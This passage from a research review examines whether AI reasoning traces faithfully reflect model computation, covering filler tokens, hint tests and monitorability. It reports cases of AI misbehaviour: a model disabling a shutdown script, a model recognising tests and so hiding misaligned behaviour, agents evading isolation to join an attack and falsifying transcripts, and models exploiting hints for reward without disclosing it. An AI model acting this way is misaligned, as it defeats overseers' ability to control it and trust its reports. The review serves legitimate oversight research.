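In some systems, a separate program computes the answer from the trace, which guarantees that the trace determines the answer. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the best-known early examples. Asked whether an apple would sink in water, the language model writes that an apple's density is about 0.75 grams per cubic centimetre, that water's is 1, and that the apple sinks only if it is denser than water. It also expresses this in Datalog, a logic programming language, and a Datalog interpreter runs the code and returns "No". For arithmetic problems the model writes Python. For household tasks it writes a goal, and a planning program works out the actions a robot should take to reach it.

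Ordinary traces don't have this guarantee. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a model that worked through a problem about selling Lego sets, arrived at $200, and then answered 0, which it had not derived. This can't happen with a solver, because it computes the answer only from the code. The code is therefore faithful by construction for that step, even when the answer is wrong. If the model had given the apple a density of 1.2, the solver would have returned "Yes", and a reader could have found the mistake. Lyu and colleagues also reported that their method was more accurate than ordinary written reasoning on nine of ten benchmarks.

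*Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar design and claims that the reasoning is faithful as long as the model formulates the problem correctly. That condition conflates faithfulness with correctness, because a bad formulation can produce the wrong answer to the original question while the code still explains how the solver got it.

The guarantee doesn't extend to how the model wrote the code, and Lyu and colleagues say they don't claim to make that stage interpretable. A reader of the apple program can see that 0.75 is less than 1, but not where the model got 0.75 or why it chose to compare densities. The model might have settled on "No" first and then written facts to match. The plain-English comments around the code are weaker evidence than the code, since the solver ignores them and the main experiments did nothing to make them match the code. The same limit applies to today's agents, which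 routinely write and run code, because a program explains its output but not why the model wrote it.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

The necessity argument gives no reason to trust a model's explanation of a decision it could have made without writing anything. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for trusting such explanations, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs.

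Most of their tasks were yes-or-no judgements based on a short profile, such as whether a patient has heart disease. A model gave its judgement and an explanation. Five other models then predicted what it would say about a similar case, which differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues call their score normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

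NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A gain of zero means the explanations made no difference, and a negative gain means they made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations improved accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which gives NSG scores of 11.0% to 36.5%. The conclusion held when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users.

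An explanation might help only because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease that any competent model could have made. To check this, Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were more useful, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues think this suggests that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But the explanation and the later judgement might agree because the same weights produced both, even if the explanation did not draw on information about the model's internal workings.

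Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to a wrong answer. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it made the car swerve into the men.

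An explanation can predict a model's behaviour perfectly and still misdescribe the process behind it. Claude falsely said that it had carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59, but anyone who believed this would have predicted the right total. Mayne and colleagues' score therefore measures something narrower than faithfulness to the internal computation. Whether this limitation matters depends on what the observer wants to know.

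### Monitorability as a target

People who oversee an AI system often want to know what it is doing and whether it is about to do harm, and they can measure how well a trace helps them find out. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) adopts a December 2025 paper's definition of monitorability as how well an observer can pick out particular features of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses a similar definition that includes actions, outputs and any other available evidence.

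An incomplete trace can meet this standard if it contains what the observer needs. Korbak and colleagues note that the activations at any one layer are also an incomplete record of the reasoning. The standard also partly avoids the problem of missing ground truth, because researchers can build a test environment in which they know whether an agent sabotaged its task, then count how often a monitor detects the sabotage. The result describes one monitor in one set of situations, so a good score may not carry over to a more capable model or one that is trying to avoid detection.

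The case for monitoring written traces is largely practical. A person or another language model can read them without first training a probe, and can notice problems that nobody thought to look for. Monitorability doesn't favour text by definition, and OpenAI says that monitors could also use actions or activations.

Some specialists in internal methods also recommend trying simple methods first, including reading the trace. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did so in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, where it wrote that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, complex environments, agents and long traces.

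In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through a list of mathematics problems, even after being instructed to allow the shutdown. Applying internal methods to a model of that size takes a lot of resources, so the researchers read its traces instead. The traces suggested that Gemini was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. To test this explanation, the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, and the model then always complied.

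The same post describes a case where internal methods did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed an internal direction associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

### Reading traces after an incident

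People already rely on traces when something goes wrong, as an investigation in August 2026 shows. The month before, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reconstructs the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw traces.

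The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked, and that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. A log of commands would have shown the attack but given much less information about why the agents took part.

However, agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, although every alteration they saw was small. Anyone who uses transcripts as evidence therefore has to establish that they are authentic as well as interpret them.

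The three investigators also had far more text than they could read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so reading traces at scale depended on other models interpreting them correctly. Even when the investigators read a passage themselves, they were sometimes unsure what it meant.

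## The case that extra computation explains the gains

A model that writes 500 tokens before it answers runs about 500 more forward passes than one that answers at once. Its answers may improve because of that extra computation, whatever the text means and whichever internal states are involved. This is H0, the null hypothesis in Wang's scheme. Some early results pointed towards it. Worked examples with incorrect steps still helped models, and so did the instruction "let's think step by step" on its own. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, took these results as a sign that the form of a trace matters at least as much as its content.

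Wang also counts the gains from search and repeated sampling in H0's favour. Models do better when they attempt a problem many times and take a majority vote, and small models that use their computation well can beat much larger ones given the same total computation. But each attempt usually contains a written trace, so these results can't show whether the gains come from the extra computation or from the text. Better evidence comes from a theorem about what writing makes possible and from experiments that replace the text with meaningless tokens.

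### What a written token adds

A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of dependent steps in one pass. Li and colleagues proved that if it writes *T* tokens before answering, it can carry out any computation made up of *T* elementary operations, even if each one depends on the last.

They state the result in terms of Boolean circuits, which combine true and false values through AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. For inputs of length *n*, the theorem is:

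SIZE[*T*(*n*)] ⊆ CoT[*T*(*n*), log *n*, 1]

The left side is the set of problems that circuits with about *T*(*n*) gates can solve. The right side is the set that a fixed-depth transformer can solve with about *T*(*n*) written tokens, using constant-precision numbers and internal states whose length grows with log *n*.

The proof uses one token per gate. For example, to compute "*x*₂ AND NOT *x*₁" with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, the model first looks up *x*₁ through attention, applies NOT and writes 1. On the next pass, it looks up *x*₂ and that 1, applies AND and writes the answer, 1.

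| Tokens written first | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log *n* | Only problems in AC⁰ with constant precision, or TC⁰ with precision that grows with log *n* |
| About *n* | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one read through the input, among others |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P/poly |

AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve when their AND and OR gates take any number of inputs. Such circuits can't even tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. TC⁰ adds gates that output the majority value of their inputs. P/poly keeps the polynomial limit on size but allows any depth.

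A very short trace adds little because a shallow circuit can try every possible version of it at once. A trace of log *n* binary tokens has only about *n* possible versions. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly concludes that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, while a linear number adds real power on sequential problems. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers with no limit on the trace can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer.

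Li and colleagues' main example of an inherently serial problem is tracking a row of five objects through a long list of shuffles. The order of the shuffles matters, so a model can't just count how often each one occurs. It can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,024 shuffles. The number of rounds grows slowly with the list, but a model with a fixed number of layers will still fail once the list is long enough, assuming that the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as complexity theorists widely conjecture. "Inherently serial" therefore means that the required depth grows with the length of the list.

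To test this, Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the shuffling problem. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote the arrangement after each shuffle solved the problem. Because written steps also give a model more to learn from during training, the researchers trained a control group to output the same intermediate arrangements without reading them back. That group failed too, though it did well at moderate lengths on adding numbers modulo 7, a problem that parallel computation can handle.

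The theorem concerns what some network could compute, and training may never find that network. The proof also allows a different network for each input length, and it doesn't establish how long a problem must be before a particular model needs to write out intermediate steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) addresses the question of length for real models. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps, and calculates upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models.

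The theorem supports H0 only in part. Written tokens add depth because they carry results from one pass to the next, so a model that writes only dots gains no depth. The tokens have to contain these results, but they could be in a private code that no person can read, which counts against the idea that the text has to be meaningful English.

### The dots experiment

Meaningless tokens can still help by making the computation wider, though not deeper, because each added position gives every layer another place to compute. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) introduces a task that needs this width.

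In the task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short strings of digits and must determine whether any three add up to zero in every place, ignoring carries and keeping only the last digit. For 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes. The first digits of the last three add to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, and the second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10, so both places end in 0. Checking every triple takes much more computation as the list grows. With enough dots after the list, the network can add a different pair at each dot, use the next layer to look for a third string that completes the sum, and check at the end whether it found one at any dot.

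Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, it reached 100% accuracy with filler dots and 66% without, even though the model without dots had trained for five times as many training steps. They describe the 66% result as near random. On a second task, counting pairs in a disguised list, the best accuracy was 95.1% with written steps, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither. Filler produced about 90% of the accuracy gain from written steps.

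The model needed special training to use the dots. Half its training examples contained dots, and the other half contained written steps that added up the pairs one by one, which the network could also do in parallel. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, roughly the level without filler. When the written examples used steps that depended on earlier results, as human working usually does, eight of nine training runs failed to transfer to dots. Commercial models of the time had no such training, and in 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better with filler than without it.

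No amount of training would make dots work as well as writing on every problem. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer given a polynomial number of blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. If the conjecture about NC¹ is right, such a transformer still couldn't solve the shuffling problem.

### Filler in more recent models

Newer models can use filler without special training. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations and on multiplication of four-digit numbers. The models had to answer without written reasoning, either immediately or after a filler sequence counting from 1 to 100. Each prompt began with ten solved examples in the same format. The table gives accuracy without and with filler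 for seven of the models.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

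Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested arithmetic. That figure is less certain because the researchers could not insert the filler into the model's reply, and they warn of selection effects in such cases. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve, since it scored 99.8% and 98.5% before any filler. Baherwani and colleagues note that the gains from filler are small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems.

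*Reading Between the Dots* reports that filler nearly doubled the accuracy of both models tested on chains of equations in which each value depends on the one before. DeepSeek V3 gained 29.9 percentage points to reach 61.0%, and Kimi K2 gained 18 to reach 36.4%. The filler probably helped the model do more reliably what it could already attempt in a single pass, rather than work through the chain serially across the dots. The chains were short enough to fit within the model's layers, and the intermediate values appeared in the same order, from earlier layers to later ones, as when the model answered at once, although they were spread over more positions.

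Results for smaller models are less clear. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested spaces, dashes and other filler on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model gained most, up to 12.4 percentage points, which they attribute to its limited capacity. But that figure is the best result from many combinations of filler type and length. With more than 1,024 added tokens, accuracy on multiple-choice questions nearly always fell to between 20% and 30%, about the same as guessing.

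### Equal length, unequal gains

Fillers of the same length often help by different amounts, which should not happen if only the amount of computation mattered. In *Reading Between the Dots*, dots, counting and the alphabet all raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on one task from 54% to about 72%, but scrambled numbers or letters left it about 10 points lower. Baherwani and colleagues found that the best filler for Qwen3-235B depended on how many solved examples came first. Lists of animals, fruits or colours cut the larger Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication to nearly 0%, because the model stopped using the short answer format and produced long outputs.

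Some of the gain may come from something other than work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues stopped Qwen3-235B's filler positions from attending to anything before them, so those positions could not process the question, but the filler still improved the model's performance on multiplication without solved examples. They suggest that filler may change how the model distributes its attention, or where the answer sits in the sequence. However, *Reading Between the Dots* reports no gain from filler placed before the question, as one would expect if the model uses filler positions to work on the question.

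Repeating the prompt is another way to add tokens without adding information. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this in early 2025 on seven models asked not to reason. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. The largest gain came when models had to find the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.3% to 97.3%. Each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the model first processes the names without access to the question. When the prompt is repeated, the model processes the names again with the question already in context. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the benefit depended on what the extra tokens contained. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made little difference, with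 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, examined whether the length of written reasoning affects accuracy. They sampled many answers to each question from each of 25 models and paired short traces with ones at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the longer traces were 0.5 percentage points less accurate for most reasoning models, and 1.9 points more accurate for a family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Where longer traces did better, the extra text tended to contain checks of the working. Restating or elaborating on a step made no difference.

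In a separate test on six models, Wang and Reid padded concise solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Fuller solutions of roughly the same length beat the padded ones on every model, by 2 to 25 points. This is strong evidence that length alone doesn't explain the gains, but weaker evidence against serial computation as the explanation, because the concise solutions already contained the main steps and the padding added no depth.

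### What a budget cannot explain

The amount of computation also can't explain why a model gives one answer rather than another. *Reading Between the Dots* reports an experiment that copied the stored states at the filler positions of one problem into a matched problem with a different intermediate value, keeping the number of tokens the same. The first problem's answer rose from 236th to 15th among the model's candidates for the second problem. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of cases, but it switched to the first problem's answer in only 6.4%. In a task that required adding two facts, most of the effect came from the positions where one of the numbers was readable, and almost none came from the rest.

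A defender of H0 can accept all this, because the hypothesis is about why extra tokens raise average accuracy, and any computation has to happen in some particular states. But this flexibility is why Wang objects that H0 explains too much. The defender can say that the model needed more computation if dots help, that it hasn't learned to use the extra positions if they don't, and that repetition is a more usable kind of computation if it works where dots fail. Each explanation may be true, but together they rule out almost nothing. H0 becomes testable when researchers say in advance which budgets they regard as equal and predict equal gains from them. The experiments with full stops and padded solutions count against that version of H0.

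H0 still sets a minimum standard for rival explanations. Anyone who credits a gain to the meaning of a trace or to a particular internal state should show that the same amount of computation without that meaning or state doesn't produce the gain. The comparison of Coconut with placeholder tokens was one such control, and Wang's own experiments compare methods with matched computation for the same reason.

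To test a claim about serial computation, a control must match the trace's serial depth as well as its token count. A hundred dots take up as many positions as a hundred-token trace, but they don't let the model build on its earlier results. A control with equal serial depth has to pass those results forward, either in tokens that people can't read or directly as internal states. Researchers can use such a control to test whether readable text matters, but not to separate computation from the internal states that carry it.

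## Do written traces report what drove the answer?

A written trace can leave out something that affected the answer, and it can include steps that made no difference. Researchers look for omissions by planting a cue in the prompt and checking whether a model that follows the cue mentions it. They look for steps that made no difference by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Both kinds of test have found misleading traces, but the measured size of the problem depends heavily on how researchers run and score the test.

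### Hint tests

In a hint test, experimenters ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours that option. If the model switches to the hinted option, they assume that the hint caused the switch and check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The score is the share of switches for which it does. The advantage is that, if the assumption holds, the experimenters know at least one thing that influenced the answer.

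Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing example questions whose correct option was always in the same position, and the models then often chose that position when it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and that the models' explanations argued in detail for the wrong answers but never mentioned the position.

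Two years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, whose results Young (2026) summarises in *Lie to Me*. Chen's team added six types of hint to questions from GPQA and from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than traces that mentioned it. Reinforcement learning on outcomes raised the rate of mentioning hints a little before the gains levelled off. When such training led models to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

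Training a model to reason at length seems to make it more likely to report what drove its answer. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training.

Young's own study, from March 2026, covers 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Five of the six hints add text to the prompt, and these led the models to switch to the hinted option 10,276 times. The sixth only moves the hinted option to the top of the list, and it rarely worked. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each trace relied on the hint as a reason for the answer. By that standard, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints they followed, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the variation. OLMo-3.1-32B and QwQ-32B are about the same size,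 but scored 81.0% and 56.3%.

The type of hint mattered a great deal. The last column of the table gives the verdicts of a second classifier.

| Hint | Claim added to the prompt | Switches | Acknowledged (Sonnet) | Acknowledged (second classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
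| Metadata | The question's data tags list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

According to Sonnet's verdicts, models acknowledged hints that involve cheating more often than hints that cite a professor's opinion or the model's own earlier answer. Young suggests that safety training encourages models to flag ethical violations, but that admitting deference may conflict with training to reason independently.

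Some switches to the hinted option may also be due to chance, because some answers are unstable and would change after almost any edit to the prompt. The unethical hint produced a switch in about 54% of runs and the consistency hint in only about 11%, so chance could account for a much larger share of the switches under the consistency hint. If a hint had no effect, a trace can omit it and still accurately report what drove the answer. A matched control, with a neutral sentence in place of the hint, would show how often answers switch to the hinted option by chance.

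Young also compared the traces with the final answers. A keyword search found apparent acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. These figures are approximate because keyword matching is crude. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but the prompt asked the model only to select one option, so a short answer could omit the hint for the same reason it omits the rest of the working. Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the final answer misses most of the acknowledgements.

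### Two verdicts on the same traces

The second classifier in the table accepted 82.6% of the traces overall, while Sonnet accepted 69.7%. The second classifier first searched each trace for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and accepted any trace that contained one. A panel of three language models then judged the rest.

A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), attributes the gap to cases such as a model writing that the professor suggested B, and then that a careful analysis of the chemical properties also leads to B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement. Sonnet tends to reject such traces because the text presents the analysis as the reason and the professor as incidental. Among the sycophancy cases, the second classifier accepted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, while only 2 showed the reverse.

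Young considers both readings defensible. Sonnet's reading is closer to faithfulness because the model had answered differently before it was shown the professor's opinion, so a trace that presents the analysis as independent is probably misleading. The looser reading suits a monitor, who can learn from the same trace that the model was shown a professor's opinion and then investigate.

The choice of classifier also affects which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the second classifier (98.9%) and seventh under Sonnet (68.3%). OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable, but the companion paper reports a rank correlation of only 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

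Differences between studies are harder still to interpret. Chen's team gave DeepSeek-R1 a faithfulness score of 39%, while Young gave it 74.8% or 94.8%, depending on the classifier. Young used more explicit hints and perhaps a later version of the model, so the higher figures don't show that DeepSeek-R1 became more faithful.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that omitting a hint does not by itself make a trace unfaithful. A network spreads its computation over many components, and any readable account has to leave most of it out. A trace that omits a hint may still report other parts of the computation accurately, in which case they would call it incomplete rather than unfaithful.

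They first ran a hint test on three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. In every setting, at least 80% of the traces in which the model switched its answer did not mention the hint. They then applied two other tests to the traces that had failed the hint test.

One test replaced the whole trace with three dots. A trace passed if this changed the answer, because the trace had then contributed to it. More than 20% of traces passed in many settings, and 60% passed for Llama-3.2-3B when black squares marked the hinted option. In a smaller experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, up to 72% passed with the black-square hint. Almost none passed when the hint appeared in metadata, except for Qwen3-32B on one set of questions.

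The other test trained the model to forget one written step at a time and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without a trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that this test could assess passed it, regardless of the task or hint.

Both tests are lenient. The first shows only that something in the trace mattered. The second passes a trace if forgetting even one step changes the answer, so longer traces have more chances to pass. A trace can pass both tests and still give a misleading account of why the model chose its answer.

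Zaman and Srivastava's main argument for incompleteness relies on a measure they call faithful@k, the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions the hint. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer in *n* samples and mentions the hint in *c* of them. Then:

faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. If 2 of 10 samples mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.20. For *k* = 5, 56 of the 252 possible sets contain neither of the samples that mention the hint, so faithful@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

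With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, the small models' scores hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a genuinely unfaithful model would not start mentioning the hint when sampled more often. They take the rise under the professor hint as a sign that the model used the hint every time and sometimes left it out of the text.

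The curves don't establish this. If a model mentions a hint in 10% of its traces at random, faithful@16 is about 0.81. If it mentions the hint in 0.1% of them, faithful@16 is under 0.02 and the curve looks flat. Different rates of mention can therefore produce both patterns, whatever the reason for the omissions. Drawing more samples also doesn't make any single trace longer, and in Chen's study the traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. For a user who reads only one trace, the relevant measure is faithful@1.

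Their stronger evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the influence that a hint has through the trace from the influence it has directly. Let *x* be the question and *c* the trace that the model writes for it, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the same with the hint present. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

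Suppose, in an invented example, that the hinted answer starts at 10%. Adding the hint but keeping the old trace raises it to 25%, a direct effect of 15 points. Removing the hint but keeping the trace written under its influence gives 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points. Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect of the professor hint on all three small models and every task. The hint changed the answers by changing the traces, even though the traces didn't mention it.

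In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show how this influence builds up. They took 40 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had followed a professor's hint without mentioning it. They copied the first few sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint, let the model finish 100 times, and repeated this with more and more of the trace. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Hinted traces also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, so the model may have been less likely to recheck its work. Macar and colleagues call this gradual influence nudged reasoning.

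Zaman and Srivastava are therefore right that a trace can omit a hint and still help produce the answer. But someone reading a trace that omits the hint sees an ordinary argument for B and can't tell that the model would have chosen C without the mention of a professor. The omitted hint is the most important part of the explanation for why the model chose B.

Much of the dispute with Barez and colleagues is about definitions. They require a faithful trace to be sound, to affect the answer, and to disclose all the relevant causes. They don't expect it to match the internal computation step for step, but if a hint reverses the answer, a trace that omits it fails, because the hint is surely a relevant cause. The soundness requirement is harder to defend. If a model makes a bad inference and reports it accurately, the trace would fail this requirement, although it is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's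 sense.

Barez and colleagues also describe traces that are wrong, not just incomplete. A model may write that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16, then use the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the trace is an inaccurate account of how the model reached its result. Barez and colleagues still value traces for communication, but they want independent checks before anyone treats a trace as an explanation. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used written traces also presented them as a way to interpret the model.

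### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Hint tests reveal little about the steps that a trace does contain. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether those steps affect the answer by changing the traces of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged four sentences.

The first test forced the model to answer after each sentence of its trace. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the model's answer after the full trace differed from its answer with no trace more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school-level science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time.

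They then had another model insert a mistake into one sentence, and let the original model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, so 7.2% of the population owned at least four. When the inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The tasks ranked in almost the same order as before, with AQuA the most sensitive to mistakes and the easy science questions the least.

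Lanham and colleagues also paraphrased the traces to check whether the model had hidden useful information in its choice of words. Accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence that it had not.

A trace can influence answers without making them much more accurate. Writing a trace raised accuracy on the LogiQA logic questions by only one percentage point, yet AQuA was the only question set where answers depended more on the trace. Lanham and colleagues suggest that models rely more on the trace when they can't do the task without it. This fits Jia and Mu's later finding that altered steps mislead models more often on harder problems.

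More recent work measures the model's confidence as well as its answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and delete everything after it. They then compare the model's margin *M* before and after, where *M* is the score of the correct answer minus the score of its strongest rival, scaled so that different models are comparable:

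drop = (*M*(clean) − *M*(corrupted)) / |*M*(clean)| × 100

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the drop is 75%. If it rises from 4 to 6, the drop is −50%, which means the corruption made the model more confident in the correct answer.

Ye and colleagues tested three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems from each of three tasks. On grade-school arithmetic, damaging the trace reduced confidence by an average of about 96% for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama-3.1 and 61% for Gemma-2. On a task that chains together statements such as "every wumpus is a zumpus", the average drop was 84% for DeepSeek-Coder, 21% for Llama-3.1 and −52% for Gemma-2. Gemma-2 still got 99% of these problems right, and they conclude that it had worked out the answer in advance and that its trace was a rationalisation. But if damaging the trace made Gemma-2 more confident, the intact trace was influencing the model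 by making it less confident.

They also report a "reasoning horizon" at 70–85% of the way through a trace, after which further steps contribute little. But across the nine combinations of model and task, the most influential step came between 63% and 100% of the way through. In two combinations it was the last step, so there were no later steps whose influence could decline. Late steps in arithmetic also tend to contain the answer, so a model that merely copied the last number it had written would score well on this measure.

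### What an unchanged answer can mean

If an answer stays the same after a step is corrupted, the model may not have needed the step, or, as with Jia and Mu's altered steps, it may have used the rest of the trace to repair the error. If it repairs the error without saying so, as in the hypotenuse example, the trace is also inaccurate.

The model may also have another route to the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of the square root of 144. A model might retrieve a memorised result, calculate the answer, and match the pattern of similar problems at the same time. If an experimenter deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from the trace, the model can still answer 12. It may have used that step when it was there and switched to another route when it was gone. Researchers have observed something similar inside networks, where one component takes over after they disable another. Some call this the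 Hydra effect.

Ye and colleagues delete everything after the corrupted step, so a small effect could mean either that the step was unimportant or that the earlier steps had already determined the answer. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two.

Edited text also introduces a problem of its own. A model continues from text that it would normally have written itself, and a sentence from someone else may be unlike anything it would write at that point. It might ignore such a sentence as out of place, or become generally less reliable, and in neither case does the result show how it treats its own steps. One way to avoid this is to cut the trace without adding anything. The truncation score in *LIFT* (2025) is the fall in the log-probability of the answer when the model loses step *i* and everything after it:

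score(*i*) = log *p*(answer | question, full trace) − log *p*(answer | question, steps before *i*)

This removes the unnatural sentence, but it measures the combined effect of all the remaining steps. It also relies on forced answering.

### Resampling

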